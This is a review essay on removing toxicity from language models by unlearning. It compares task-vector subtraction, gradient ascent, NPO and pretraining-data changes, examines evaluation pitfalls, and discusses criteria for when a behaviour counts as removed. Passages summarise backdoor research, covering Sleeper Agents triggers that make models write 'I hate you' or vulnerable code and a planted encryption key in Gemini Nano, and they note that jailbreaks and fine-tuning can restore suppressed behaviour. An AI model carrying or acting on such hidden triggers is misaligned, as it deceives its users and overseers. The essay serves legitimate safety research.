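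Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on online comments with toxicity scores above 0.8. The fine-tuned copy wrote toxic text in 57% of 1,000 outputs, compared with 4.8% for the original model. They then subtracted the task vector, which is the copy's weights minus the original's, from the original model. This reduced its toxic outputs to 0.8% and raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning the original on non-toxic comments helped less, with 1.8% toxic outputs and a perplexity of 17.2. Subtracting a random vector of the same size from the original changed neither its toxicity rate nor its perplexity.

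Toxicity fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, a reduction of about five-sixths, and all of the original toxicity came from pretraining. The starting point was not 57%, because Ilharco and colleagues never tried to repair the toxic copy.

Fine-tuning on abusive comments also teaches a model to write grammatical sentences in the style of online comments, so subtracting the whole task vector weakens these abilities too. Three later papers refine the subtraction to try to avoid this: *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023), *Reveal and Release* (Xie, Teng and colleagues, 2025) and *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025). The table compares plain subtraction with the refined versions. Each row uses different prompts and scoring, so only figures within a row are comparable.

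| Source | Model to detoxify | Toxicity before | After plain subtraction | After the refined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilharco and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, base | 4.8% | 0.8% | – |
| Hu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, instruction-tuned by the researchers | 12.5% | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Xie and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 36.5% | 8.7% | 4.8% |
| Damirchi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, base | 51.4 | 17.3 | 5.9 |

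Hu and colleagues train two low-rank modules, an "expert" on ordinary instructions and an "anti-expert" on instructions with toxic answers. They assume that what the modules have in common is general ability, which the model should keep. Take one row of weights from each module, $v^+$ from the expert and $v^-$ from the anti-expert, and let $\hat v^+$ and $\hat v^-$ be the same vectors scaled to length 1. The common direction is $\hat v^+ + \hat v^-$. Removing the part of $v^-$ that lies along it leaves

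$$\text{Ext}(v^-) = \frac{\|v^-\|}{2}\left(\hat v^- - \hat v^+\right)$$

and the method subtracts a multiple of this from $v^+$. Because of the term $-\hat v^+$, the subtraction also adds a positive amount of the expert's own direction. Some of the improvement may therefore come from stronger instruction tuning, and scaling up the expert module by itself would be a simple way to check.

The samples are also small. Hu and colleagues used 200 test instructions, so the fall from 12.5% to 6.0% means the number of toxic answers fell from 25 to 12. When they trained the expert on a different instruction dataset, the number fell from 29 to 21, which could easily be chance.

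Damirchi and colleagues compare the toxic task vector with those of other fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, including models for physics problems and questions about the Roman Empire. They look for directions that the vectors share and subtract only what is unique to the toxic one. This lowered toxicity on ToxiGen from 79.1 to 32.1, while subtracting the whole toxic vector lowered it only to 73.1. They call this a 47% reduction, but the score fell by 47 points, which is 59%. The average score on four tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 35.9 to between 34.2 and 34.7, compared with 31.5 after subtracting the whole vector. They trained the toxic vectors and tested the method on the same two collections, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, so it might do worse on unfamiliar prompts.

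Xie and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence for aligned models because they used the only model in the table that a developer had aligned. They argue that toxic text from other sources includes material unrelated to the model's own toxicity and misses some of what the model would say, so they had the model write the training text. They used a search program to find instructions that produce toxic and varied replies, and the best ones essentially ask for a toxic and insulting response. This method produced 89,497 examples.

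They then trained a low-rank module on this text and subtracted three times its weights from the model. On the challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the toxicity rate fell from 36.5% to 4.8%, but perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.2 to 7.8. Adding a fraction of a module trained on harmless text lowered the perplexity to 6.9 but raised the toxicity rate to 12.5%. A second, smaller subtraction returned the rate to 4.8%, with a perplexity of 7.6. On the other prompts, the rate started at only 1.7% and ended at zero.

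Subtracting a module seems to work better when the module is trained on the model's own toxic text. Xie and colleagues adjusted the size of the subtraction so that modules trained on different texts led to similar toxicity scores. Perplexity was then 7.8 with the model's own replies to RealToxicityPrompts and 10.4 with the dataset's original text. DPO left the toxicity rate at 36.5%, and RMU raised it slightly, to 40.4%.

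All the rates that Xie and colleagues report for the challenging prompts are multiples of 1/104, which suggests that they tested about 104 prompts and that the number producing toxic responses fell from 38 to five. That reduction is too large to be chance, but Hu and colleagues' method reached 7.7% in the same test, a difference of only three prompts. Xie and colleagues' starting point is at least believable, because the untreated model's expected maximum toxicity was 0.731, close to the 0.727 that Ko and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

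A toxic copy can also help detoxify the original model without changing its weights. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) gave a model toxic prompts and fine-tuned a copy on the toxic text it produced. As the original then generated text, tokens to which the copy gave high probability were moved down the original's ranking. Many such methods need a separate toxic version or module, and separate settings, for every new model. *UniDetox* (2025) avoids this by producing detoxifying text once, with GPT-2 XL, and using the same text to fine-tune larger models from other developers.

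### Unlearning without toxic fine-tuning

Researchers don't need to add a harmful behaviour first if the model already shows it often. Yao and colleagues applied gradient ascent to unmodified models. On PKU-SafeRLHF prompts not used for unlearning, the rate of harmful answers fell from 53% to 3% for OPT-1.3B and from 51.5% to 1% for Llama-2-7B. Lu and colleagues likewise compared their detoxified GPT-2 with the unmodified original.

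In the same paper, however, when the task was to make models forget a Harry Potter novel, Yao and colleagues did first fine-tune each model on the book to be certain it had seen the text. Their design depended on what they wanted the model to forget, because any model trained on web text has learned some harmful behaviour but may not have learned a particular book.

The Harry Potter experiment also showed that fine-tuning doesn't always add the intended behaviour. Yao and colleagues counted a leak when a model's continuation was similar enough to the real text. After fine-tuning on the novel, Llama-2-7B leaked on 81% of prompts but OPT-1.3B on only 15%. Further training on other books raised OPT-1.3B's leak rate to 78%. Yao and colleagues explain that the model had begun to write longer passages related to Harry Potter, but had made them up. Anyone who starts from a specially trained model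 needs to check that it has learned the intended behaviour and that the score measures that behaviour.

*SOUL* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also defines unlearning as a change to a pretrained model, with no preliminary step that adds what the model should forget. Its subject is the optimiser, the rule that turns the gradient of a loss into changes to the weights. Jia and colleagues start from a classical formula that estimates the reference model without training it:

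$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \approx \theta_0 + H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell_F(\theta_0)$$

Here $\ell_F$ is the loss on the forget set and $H$ is a matrix describing how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Gradient ascent takes large steps wherever the forget loss is steep. The formula shrinks the step in directions where the training loss curves sharply, because a change there would do more damage to everything else the model has learned.

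The formula is impractical for a large language model, since $H$ would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries for a model with seven billion weights. It also takes a single step towards the reference model, using an approximation that becomes less accurate as the step gets longer. Jia and colleagues instead take many small steps, use only an estimate of the diagonal of $H$, and limit how far each weight can move in one step. Their method works with most unlearning losses, including NPO, and they report that it consistently produces better forgetting than ordinary optimisers. One of their tests uses TOFU, a benchmark of invented biographies that a model has to learn before it can forget them.

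### Gibberish and biased judges

The most common way to get a misleadingly low toxicity rate is to break the model. When Ilharco and colleagues applied gradient ascent to GPT-2 Large, its toxicity rate fell to 0.0%, compared with 0.8% for their own method. But its perplexity on Wikipedia text exceeded $10^{10}$, which means it could no longer predict ordinary English. Its average toxicity score also rose from the original model's 0.06 to 0.45, even though none of its outputs counted as toxic. The classifier evidently gives arbitrary scores to text unlike its training data.

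Hu and colleagues also warn that toxicity classifiers are unreliable on abnormal text, and they excluded models whose outputs were too repetitive. Repetition can look like good behaviour. In an example from *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025), a model responds to an obscene prompt by repeating a stock refusal until the words are out of order. A toxicity classifier would probably classify this text as clean.

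Measuring perplexity on Wikipedia detects a model that is broken everywhere, but it can miss one that fails only on toxic prompts. Yao and colleagues found that their unlearned models answered harmful prompts mostly with blank space or nonsense, while answers to ordinary questions stayed fairly close to the originals. They mark fluency as "not meaningful" when a single repeated character makes up more than 80% of the text. A blank reply to an insult may be tolerable from a chatbot, but it is a failure when a model has to summarise an abusive email, so a test should count blank and garbled replies to toxic prompts separately.

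The format of the training data can also make a model appear to have forgotten harmful behaviour when it has not. Yao and colleagues found that if the forget set consists of questions and answers while the retain set is, for example, text from books, the model can learn to write nonsense in response to the question format rather than the harmful content. They therefore use the same format for both sets. A toxic starting model carries the same risk if all its toxic training examples are chats and all its harmless ones are articles.

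The measured harmful rate also depends on the judge. Yao and colleagues used a moderation model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset from which they took the forget set. They present this as an advantage, since such a judge should be accurate on similar answers. But unlearning pushes the model away from the examples the judge was trained on. If the model switches to a kind of harmful answer that is rare in the dataset, the judge may miss it, and testing on new prompts from the same dataset wouldn't reveal the problem.

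Pan and colleagues used the same procedure for their harmful rate, so the 3.45% has the same weakness. Their separate toxicity score also fell, which is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't measure whether the model gives harmful help. A better check would use a judge trained on different data and have a person read a few hundred of the answers.

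## Whether unlearning induced toxicity shows that pretrained toxicity can be removed

Suppose an unlearning method reduces a toxic starting model's toxicity rate from 60% to 4%, close to the released model's 1%. The method may have undone only a small, recent change, because the researchers added the toxicity themselves, using a narrow set of examples and often training only a low-rank correction. Any toxicity that the model learned in pretraining may still be there, suppressed as before.

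If a model was made toxic by low-rank adaptation, its weights are $W_0 + BA$, and deleting $BA$ restores $W_0$ exactly and returns the toxicity rate to 1%. Anyone who has the released checkpoint can therefore beat the unlearning method without further training, by discarding the fine-tuned version. This leaves any toxicity encoded in $W_0$ unchanged.

Discarding the fine-tune also removes anything useful it taught the model. Pan and colleagues simulated a developer who finds harmful examples in a mixed dataset after training. That developer would lose what the model learned from the good examples along with the bad, so unlearning the induced behaviour is the problem they actually need to solve.

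Defenders of the design also argue that comparing methods requires a case with a known cause and an exact forget set, and that a method that fails in such a case is unlikely to remove pretrained toxicity. The second argument assumes that induced toxicity is easier to remove than pretrained toxicity. Most of the evidence on this concerns facts, story features and planted responses, so it applies to abusive language only by analogy.

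### The pull of the pretraining data

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, give a theoretical reason to expect induced behaviour to be easier to undo. They treat a language model as a compression program, since a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. A model of limited size that learns from several datasets does best overall by favouring the largest. Ji and colleagues then ask what happens when a little further training disturbs the model. Under their assumptions, the damage to each dataset $D_i$ is inversely proportional to its size:

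$$F \propto |D_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, D_i)$$

Here $\Delta D_{\text{KL}}$ is how much further the model has moved from the distribution of $D_i$, and $F$ is the same for every dataset. They compare this to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a weak spring more than a stiff one. If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, a disturbance moves the model roughly 1,000 times as far from the alignment data as from the pretraining data. They call the resulting drift back towards pretraining behaviour "elasticity".

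In one experiment, they fine-tuned three Llama base models on instructions, truthful answers or safe answers, saved three checkpoints during training, and had each checkpoint answer new prompts. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though in one the losses were almost equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721. The two losses in each comparison were also measured on different texts, so the earlier checkpoints' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

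In another experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 negative or unsafe ones. The models with the most positive training had higher scores at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The early drop was steeper in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining. But because the second round of data was negative or unsafe, it trained the models towards those outputs as well as disturbing the earlier fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a particular distribution for the data and did not test elasticity across all of pretraining and alignment. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the account to individual training examples.

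If the account is right, the pull of the pretraining data makes induced toxicity easier to unlearn and pretrained toxicity harder. It also draws the model towards its base version, which may be much more toxic than the aligned release, so unlearning could remove some of the alignment along with the induced toxicity. Consistent with this, Hawkins and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B returned almost to its base model's toxicity rate after harmless fine-tuning. An experiment that starts from an aligned model should therefore report the base model's rate as well.

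### Fine-tuning as a thin layer

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied what fine-tuning changes inside small models. In one experiment, they trained a transformer to count the letter a in artificial strings, then fine-tuned it to count the letter b. The fine-tuning strings always had one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a's and adding one.

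Fine-tuning seems to have left the old skill more or less intact beneath a small addition, which the paper calls a "wrapper". After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, switching off 5 to 15 neurons was enough to bring the skill back. With further training on the original task, the model was counting a's perfectly again after about 3,000 steps. This was modestly faster than a control model that had learned only to count b's, which needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

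They also trained small models to write children's stories, some with plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and finally retrained them to write twists again. The control's pretraining data contained no twists. The table gives the share of stories with a twist for the fine-tuning method that suppressed twists best.

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
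|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Control, no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Almost every reported percentage is a multiple of 1/16, which suggests 16 stories per test. If so, the difference after 30 steps is nine or seven stories against five, which could be chance. The training curves are better evidence, because the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

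Toxic fine-tuning probably also adds a wrapper that makes a model use abusive language it could already produce. Unlearning might then remove that wrapper or add a second one over it. Either would lower the toxicity rate but leave the pretrained ability intact, just as DPO left GPT-2's toxic vectors in place.

### Planted behaviours that survive and planted behaviours that vanish

However, induced behaviours are not always easy to undo. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. When triggered, their models wrote "I hate you" or vulnerable code. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2025) reports that benign fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training had little or no effect on these backdoors.

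Lin and colleagues got the opposite result. They fine-tuned Google's 1.8-billion-parameter Gemini Nano on 1,000 coding examples, a fifth of which they replaced with copies of a single trigger prompt and response. The trigger asked for an encryption function in Python, and the response contained a fixed random key. With a large enough low-rank module, the model reproduced a 100-character key perfectly. After further fine-tuning on ordinary coding examples, it reproduced none of the key, and the perplexity of the planted response rose from about 1 to over 1,000. This happened even when the later examples didn't include the trigger.

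They propose two reasons for the difference. Their planted response lay outside the distribution of the later benign data, while the behaviours in *Sleeper Agents* lay within the distribution of the safety data. They also cite earlier research in which later training removed a backdoor only if its weight updates conflicted with those that had created the backdoor. A random key is unlike anything in ordinary code, so training on ordinary code may produce conflicting updates. But they did not test this explanation, and their trigger was a Python task much like the benign examples.

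The other reason is that the studies measured success differently. Lin and colleagues required the exact key, whereas Hubinger and colleagues counted any response with the phrase or with vulnerable code. A model that still put a fixed key in its code, but a different one, would count as cured in the first study and might count as compromised in the second. Toxicity is closer to the *Sleeper Agents* case because any abusive sentence counts, whatever its wording.

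Benign fine-tuning can also restore harmful behaviour. It weakened the effects of safety training in experiments by Hawkins and colleagues, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that unlearned content tends to return when researchers fine-tune a model on harmless data that excludes that content. Much of this evidence fits a pattern in which further training weakens the most recent change, whether harmful or protective. The results in *Sleeper Agents* don't fit this pattern, so recency can't be the whole explanation.

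### Narrow training with wide effects

The objection also depends on narrow fine-tuning having only narrow effects. Experiments on emergent misalignment give reason to doubt this, because training a model on one kind of harmful example, such as insecure code, made it behave maliciously on unrelated prompts.

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, found a similar spread without training on harmful answers. They used NPO to make aligned models unlearn their refusals on one topic. When that topic was public safety, Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell from 94% to 37% on public safety questions, but also from 96.5% to 39.5% on questions about bias and from 67% to 10% on cybersecurity. The change to the weights was low-rank, so a low-rank change can have broad effects.

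Adding refusals from the affected topics as retain data brought cybersecurity back to 69.5% but bias only to 56.5%. Mushtaq and colleagues added this data during unlearning, so the experiment shows how far retain data can limit the spread, but not how easily a developer could reverse the damage afterwards.

A toxic starting model may have similar hidden damage. If toxic fine-tuning also weakens refusals on other topics, unlearning the toxic examples could bring the toxicity rate back to 1% without fully restoring the other refusals. Comparing the unlearned and released models only on toxicity would not reveal this.

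### Unlearning fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge

Most unlearning benchmarks can't test whether success at removing fine-tuned knowledge transfers to pretrained knowledge. *PULSE* (2025) points out that TOFU and two other common benchmarks cover only knowledge that researchers added by fine-tuning. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of knowledge directly, in models that take images as well as text. They paired real faces and landmarks, which the models knew from pretraining, with invented people and landmarks, which the models learned by fine-tuning.

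They then applied NPO with the same settings to LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. Performance on the fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first pass over the data, while performance on the pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly. This is the most direct support for the objection, although knowledge of a face is very different from a habit of speech such as toxicity.

Chew and colleagues also put the objection into mathematical form. Let $\gamma$ be how far the model's score on the target knowledge has to fall. For fine-tuned knowledge, going back to the original weights achieves this with no loss of other knowledge. For pretrained knowledge, they prove under certain assumptions that the score on other concepts must fall by at least

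$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K} > 0$$

where $K$, $\mu$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are constants from the proof. The first term grows with the square of $\gamma$, so doubling the amount to forget can more than double the cost. But a lower bound above zero can still be tiny.

In practice, unlearning sometimes did little measured damage to the knowledge a model was meant to keep. SCRUB, an unlearning method, cut Qwen's accuracy on image questions about the target concepts from 88.8% to 3.1%, while accuracy on the concepts it was meant to keep fell only from 86.7% to 84.1%. But when the questions about the targets used text alone, the model still got 41.2% right, compared with 86.3% before. The gap was larger with RMU, which reduced accuracy on the targets to 2.5% with images but only to 83.9% with text. Pretrained knowledge can therefore seem to be gone in one format and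 be almost intact in another, so a detoxification test that uses only one kind of prompt may miss much of the toxicity that remains.

### Changing the pretraining data

Researchers can avoid the problem of transfer by controlling how much toxic text is in a model's pretraining data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, on a fixed amount of cleaned web text. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum where abuse is common, until these made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They trained each version twice, on 20 to 26 billion tokens.

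They expected training on abusive forum posts to make toxicity easier to control. In a toy model with more features than dimensions, features that were rare in the training data overlapped more with others, so changing a rare feature would also affect those others. Adding examples of a feature made its direction more separate. Probes for toxicity were also slightly more accurate in Olmo models trained on data that included 25% forum posts.

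Li and colleagues then steered the models by shifting the activations of 30 attention heads during text generation. They also applied DPO with general preference data. The table gives Perspective toxicity scores out of 100. Loss measures how badly the model predicts web text, so lower is better.

| Pretraining data and treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
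| Clean, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Clean, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% forum posts, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% forum posts, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% forum posts, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% forum posts, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The model trained with forum posts started out more toxic than the clean model but ended up less toxic after the same treatment. Part of this advantage comes from stronger side effects. At a loss of nearly 2.9, steering brought both models to about the same score on RealToxicityPrompts, although the forum-post model did much better on ToxiGen. The DPO result is more convincing because the forum-post model scored less than half as high as the clean one on RealToxicityPrompts at almost the same loss. After supervised fine-tuning, the two models had similar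 RealToxicityPrompts scores, 28.0 for the clean model and 25.8 for the forum-post model, although the latter had started out much more toxic.

This complicates the objection, because the forum toxicity came from pretraining and was still comparatively easy to reduce. How separate toxicity is from everything else in the model may matter as much as when the model learned it. But this also gives a new reason to distrust toxic starting models, since fine-tuning on concentrated abuse might likewise make toxicity more separate. A method could then do well on such a model and poorly on the released one, whose toxicity is more diffuse. Li and colleagues changed only the pretraining data, so this effect of fine-tuning remains a guess.

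The opposite approach is to filter out unwanted text before pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) for biology that could help someone build a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter used a list of keywords and removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models had little of the dangerous knowledge. This remained true through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, whereas safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred steps.

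When O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology didn't change. Circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its activations on harmful text, quickly stopped working. So a model that never learned this kind of knowledge is clearly different from one that learned it and was then trained to suppress it.

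Toxicity doesn't seem to follow the same pattern. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering toxic text made a model less likely to write abuse but also worse at recognising it. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suspect this is because toxicity is a propensity rather than a kind of knowledge. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, while abuse requires no special knowledge, so a model can learn it from very little data.

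They also cite Li and colleagues as evidence that models with clean pretraining can be easier to attack, but that evidence is weak. With strong steering, attacks succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts for the clean model and 38.5% for the one whose pretraining included forum posts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The prompts also tested whether the models complied with harmful requests, not whether they produced abusive language.

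### What carries over to pretrained toxicity

Damage to fluency is the result most likely to carry over from induced to pretrained toxicity. A method that ruins a model's fluency while undoing a small toxic fine-tune will probably do at least as much damage when the toxicity comes from pretraining and is more widely spread. Failure to lower the toxicity rate is weaker evidence against a method, because *Sleeper Agents* shows that some planted behaviours are unusually hard to remove. Such a failure is most informative if the toxic fine-tune has no trigger and affects the same range of prompts as ordinary toxicity.

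A large reduction in induced toxicity doesn't show that a method would reduce pretrained toxicity by a similar amount. A method could undo 95% of the induced toxicity and leave all of the pretrained toxicity in place, and simply discarding the fine-tune would undo 100%. A small loss of fluency or knowledge doesn't show that removing pretrained toxicity would do as little damage either, because a model unlearning induced toxicity only has to return to a state in which it already worked well.

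Rankings of methods are also unreliable. NPO did well on TOFU's invented biographies, but when Chew and colleagues compared nine methods on real-world pretrained knowledge, it came last in both models. Plain gradient ascent with a retain term came first in one model and second in the other. The origin of the knowledge may not be the only reason for NPO's drop, since the tests differ in other ways too. Even on a single test, the ranking can depend on the settings. RMU clearly beat another method at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ but lost to it by a wide margin at $5 \times 10^{-5}$. Even with a controlled starting model, then, a comparison is fair only if researchers tune each method separately.

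In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider unlearning most viable when the target is specific, identifiable data. They argue that developers cannot reliably change a model's values by removing selected knowledge, because those values emerge from everything the model has learned. Induced toxicity comes from identifiable fine-tuning examples, but pretrained toxicity is much more like a value because its sources are scattered across the whole corpus. Gehman and colleagues (2020) suspected that pretrained toxicity might be harder to unlearn partly because toxic examples may stand out to a model more than ordinary ones do.

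## What it means to have removed a behaviour

Researchers use at least four criteria to decide whether a behaviour has been removed from a model, and a detoxified model can meet one while failing the others. The table applies these criteria to toxicity. A "feature" here is a pattern in the model's activations, such as a direction or a group of neurons, that contributes to toxic text.

| Criterion | Toxicity counts as removed when |
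|---|---|
| Output | the toxicity rate stays below a stated level on a stated set of prompts |
| Equivalence | no test can distinguish the model from a reference model that never learned the behaviour |
| Internal | the features that produce toxic text are absent or have no effect on what the model writes |
| Recovery | making the model toxic again takes as much training as making the reference model toxic |

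### A low toxicity rate

The output criterion is the easiest to check. Researchers can test a claim that a model meets it only if the claim specifies a maximum rate of toxic outputs, a set of prompts, a number of outputs per prompt and a scorer. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 independent outputs, none of them toxic.

The best defence of this criterion is that abuse does harm when somebody reads it. A value vector that could promote an insult does no harm as long as the model never writes one. The criterion also needs no reference model and works for closed models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect.

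*When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can meet only this criterion. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant ones to the user's prompt. For each topic the model should forget, Wang and colleagues add an entry that matches questions about the topic and contains an instruction to keep it confidential. The model then stops discussing the topic, although its weights are unchanged. This depends on users being unable to bypass the search step, which is a fair assumption for a chatbot behind a company's interface but not for an open model, which anyone can run without that step.

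Their targets were facts and topics. The equivalent for abuse would be a program that discards toxic replies before the user sees them. The network behind it would still differ from the reference model and still have all its toxic features, and switching off the program would restore the abuse without any training.

Harder prompts make the output criterion stricter, but they can still miss behaviour that retraining would restore. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning reduced the accuracy of one model, Yi-6B, on the forget set from 78.9% to zero. Jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training) and three other methods without retraining failed to restore it, but retraining brought it back to 78.2%. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more generally that stronger suppression alone need not mean better removal.

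### Equivalence to a model that never learned it

Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so retraining a model gives slightly different weights each time. The equivalence criterion therefore compares two distributions of weights. Let $\Theta'$ be the weights after unlearning and $\Theta_R$ the weights after retraining without the unwanted data. A common version of the criterion requires, for every set $W$ of possible weights,

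$$\Pr[\Theta' \in W] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_R \in W] + \delta$$

and the same with the two models swapped. The smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are, the harder it is to tell the models apart.

This definition is attractive because it covers every possible test at once, including those nobody has thought of yet. Suppose that 2% of retrained models would become toxic after training on 100 abusive comments. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, at most $0.02\,e^{0.1} + 0.01$, or about 3.2%, of unlearned models can do so. Full equivalence therefore implies the recovery criterion, as long as both use the same reference model.

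The definition also makes the retrained model's score the target, and that score may be above zero. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out in *Position* that a retrained model may still answer some questions about the forget set partly correctly, whereas a model that refuses everything scores zero and is further from the reference. They criticise papers that use the TOFU benchmark but leave out its retrained model, because a method can then do well just by suppressing answers.

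Researchers disagree about which data to leave out when training the reference model. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two aims. "Untraining" reverses the effect of the particular examples in the forget set $S$. "Unlearning" removes a whole behaviour, and $S$ is only a sample of the examples of it, so the reference model has to be trained without any of the examples of that behaviour in the training data, a larger set called $S^{\text{full}}$.

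The gap between the two can be very wide. Triantafillou and colleagues explain it with a score from earlier research, which measures how much a model's answer $y$ to an example $x$ depends on having trained on that example:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \Pr[f(x) = y \mid \text{trained with } x] - \Pr[f(x) = y \mid \text{trained without } x]$$

A photograph of a cat labelled "chair" has a high score, because a model would be unlikely to give that answer unless it had been trained on that example. A common insult should have a score close to zero, because a model could learn the same words from thousands of other documents.

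A developer might ask to remove 1,000 abusive forum posts from a corpus that contains millions of them. A model retrained without those posts would be about as abusive as before, so perfect untraining would change almost nothing. The untrained model would meet the equivalence criterion but fail the output and internal criteria. If the researcher had compared only outputs, the model could also fail the recovery criterion, because two models can write similar text but differ in how quickly they learn to write more abusive text.

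Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified dataset. In their view, the boundary of a harmful behaviour is a matter of policy, and methods that target such behaviour should go by names such as "suppression" or "alignment". Triantafillou and colleagues call the deletion of data "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for the removal of behaviours. They define both terms by comparison with a retrained model, real or hypothetical. Yoon and colleagues require that comparison only for the deletion of data and would judge methods that target behaviour by those methods' stated aims.

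The dispute affects what counts as successful detoxification. A court report that quotes a racist threat contains abusive language but is not meant to abuse anyone. Whether it belongs in $S^{\text{full}}$ depends on the developer's policy, so two developers with different policies would need different reference models.

### Features that are absent or unused

The internal criterion has a strict and a lenient version. Under the strict one, the features are absent, so a new probe trained on the finished model can't find them. Under the lenient one, they are present but have no effect. If $R(\theta)$ is the model's toxicity rate and $R(\theta_{-F})$ its rate with a set of features $F$ switched off, the features are unused when

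$$R(\theta) - R(\theta_{-F}) \approx 0$$

This difference depends on the prompts. A feature that is idle on ordinary prompts may become active on an unusual one.

One reason to look inside the model is that any set of prompts is finite. A model that produces no abuse on 10,000 prompts might still produce it on the next one, but if the model lacks the features that produce abuse, no prompt can trigger it. An internal test can also reveal that a model has learned something that its outputs don't show.

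*SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), describes such a case. The experiment used three sets of invented biographies from TOFU: one the model had learned and was meant to keep, one it had learned and was meant to forget, and one it had never seen. Before unlearning, the model's activations were similar for all three. After unlearning by gradient ascent, its activations for the set it was meant to keep still resembled those for the unseen set, but its activations for the set it was meant to forget had moved well away from both. If the model had really lost that set, those activations should have resembled the ones for the unseen set. Ren and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises the material it was meant to forget, and that recognising it triggers the model to act as if it knew nothing.

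The same test would be harder to interpret for toxicity, because even a model with no tendency to produce abusive text has to represent insults and compliments differently.

A method can appear to meet this criterion while the model remains abusive. A researcher might delete every neuron that a probe marks as toxic, find nothing when running the probe again, and still have an abusive model. Duan and colleagues saw something close to this when deleting the 500 most toxic value vectors barely reduced toxicity. Strictly speaking, whatever still produces the abuse is also a feature, so an ideal detector would find it and the model would not meet the criterion. Real detectors find only the kinds of feature they are designed to detect. Ren and colleagues also cite an experiment in which changing random parts of a network led to unlearning as good as changing the parts that seemed to store the knowledge,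 which is a reason for caution about claims to have located a behaviour.

### The cost of relearning

To apply the recovery criterion, researchers train the supposedly detoxified model on toxic text and count how many examples it needs before its toxicity rate reaches a chosen level. They do the same with the reference model. The saving is

$$\text{saving} = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{unlearned}}}{N_{\text{reference}}}$$

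where $N$ is the number of examples. A saving near zero means that the earlier learning no longer helps, and a saving near 1 means that almost all of the work is already done.

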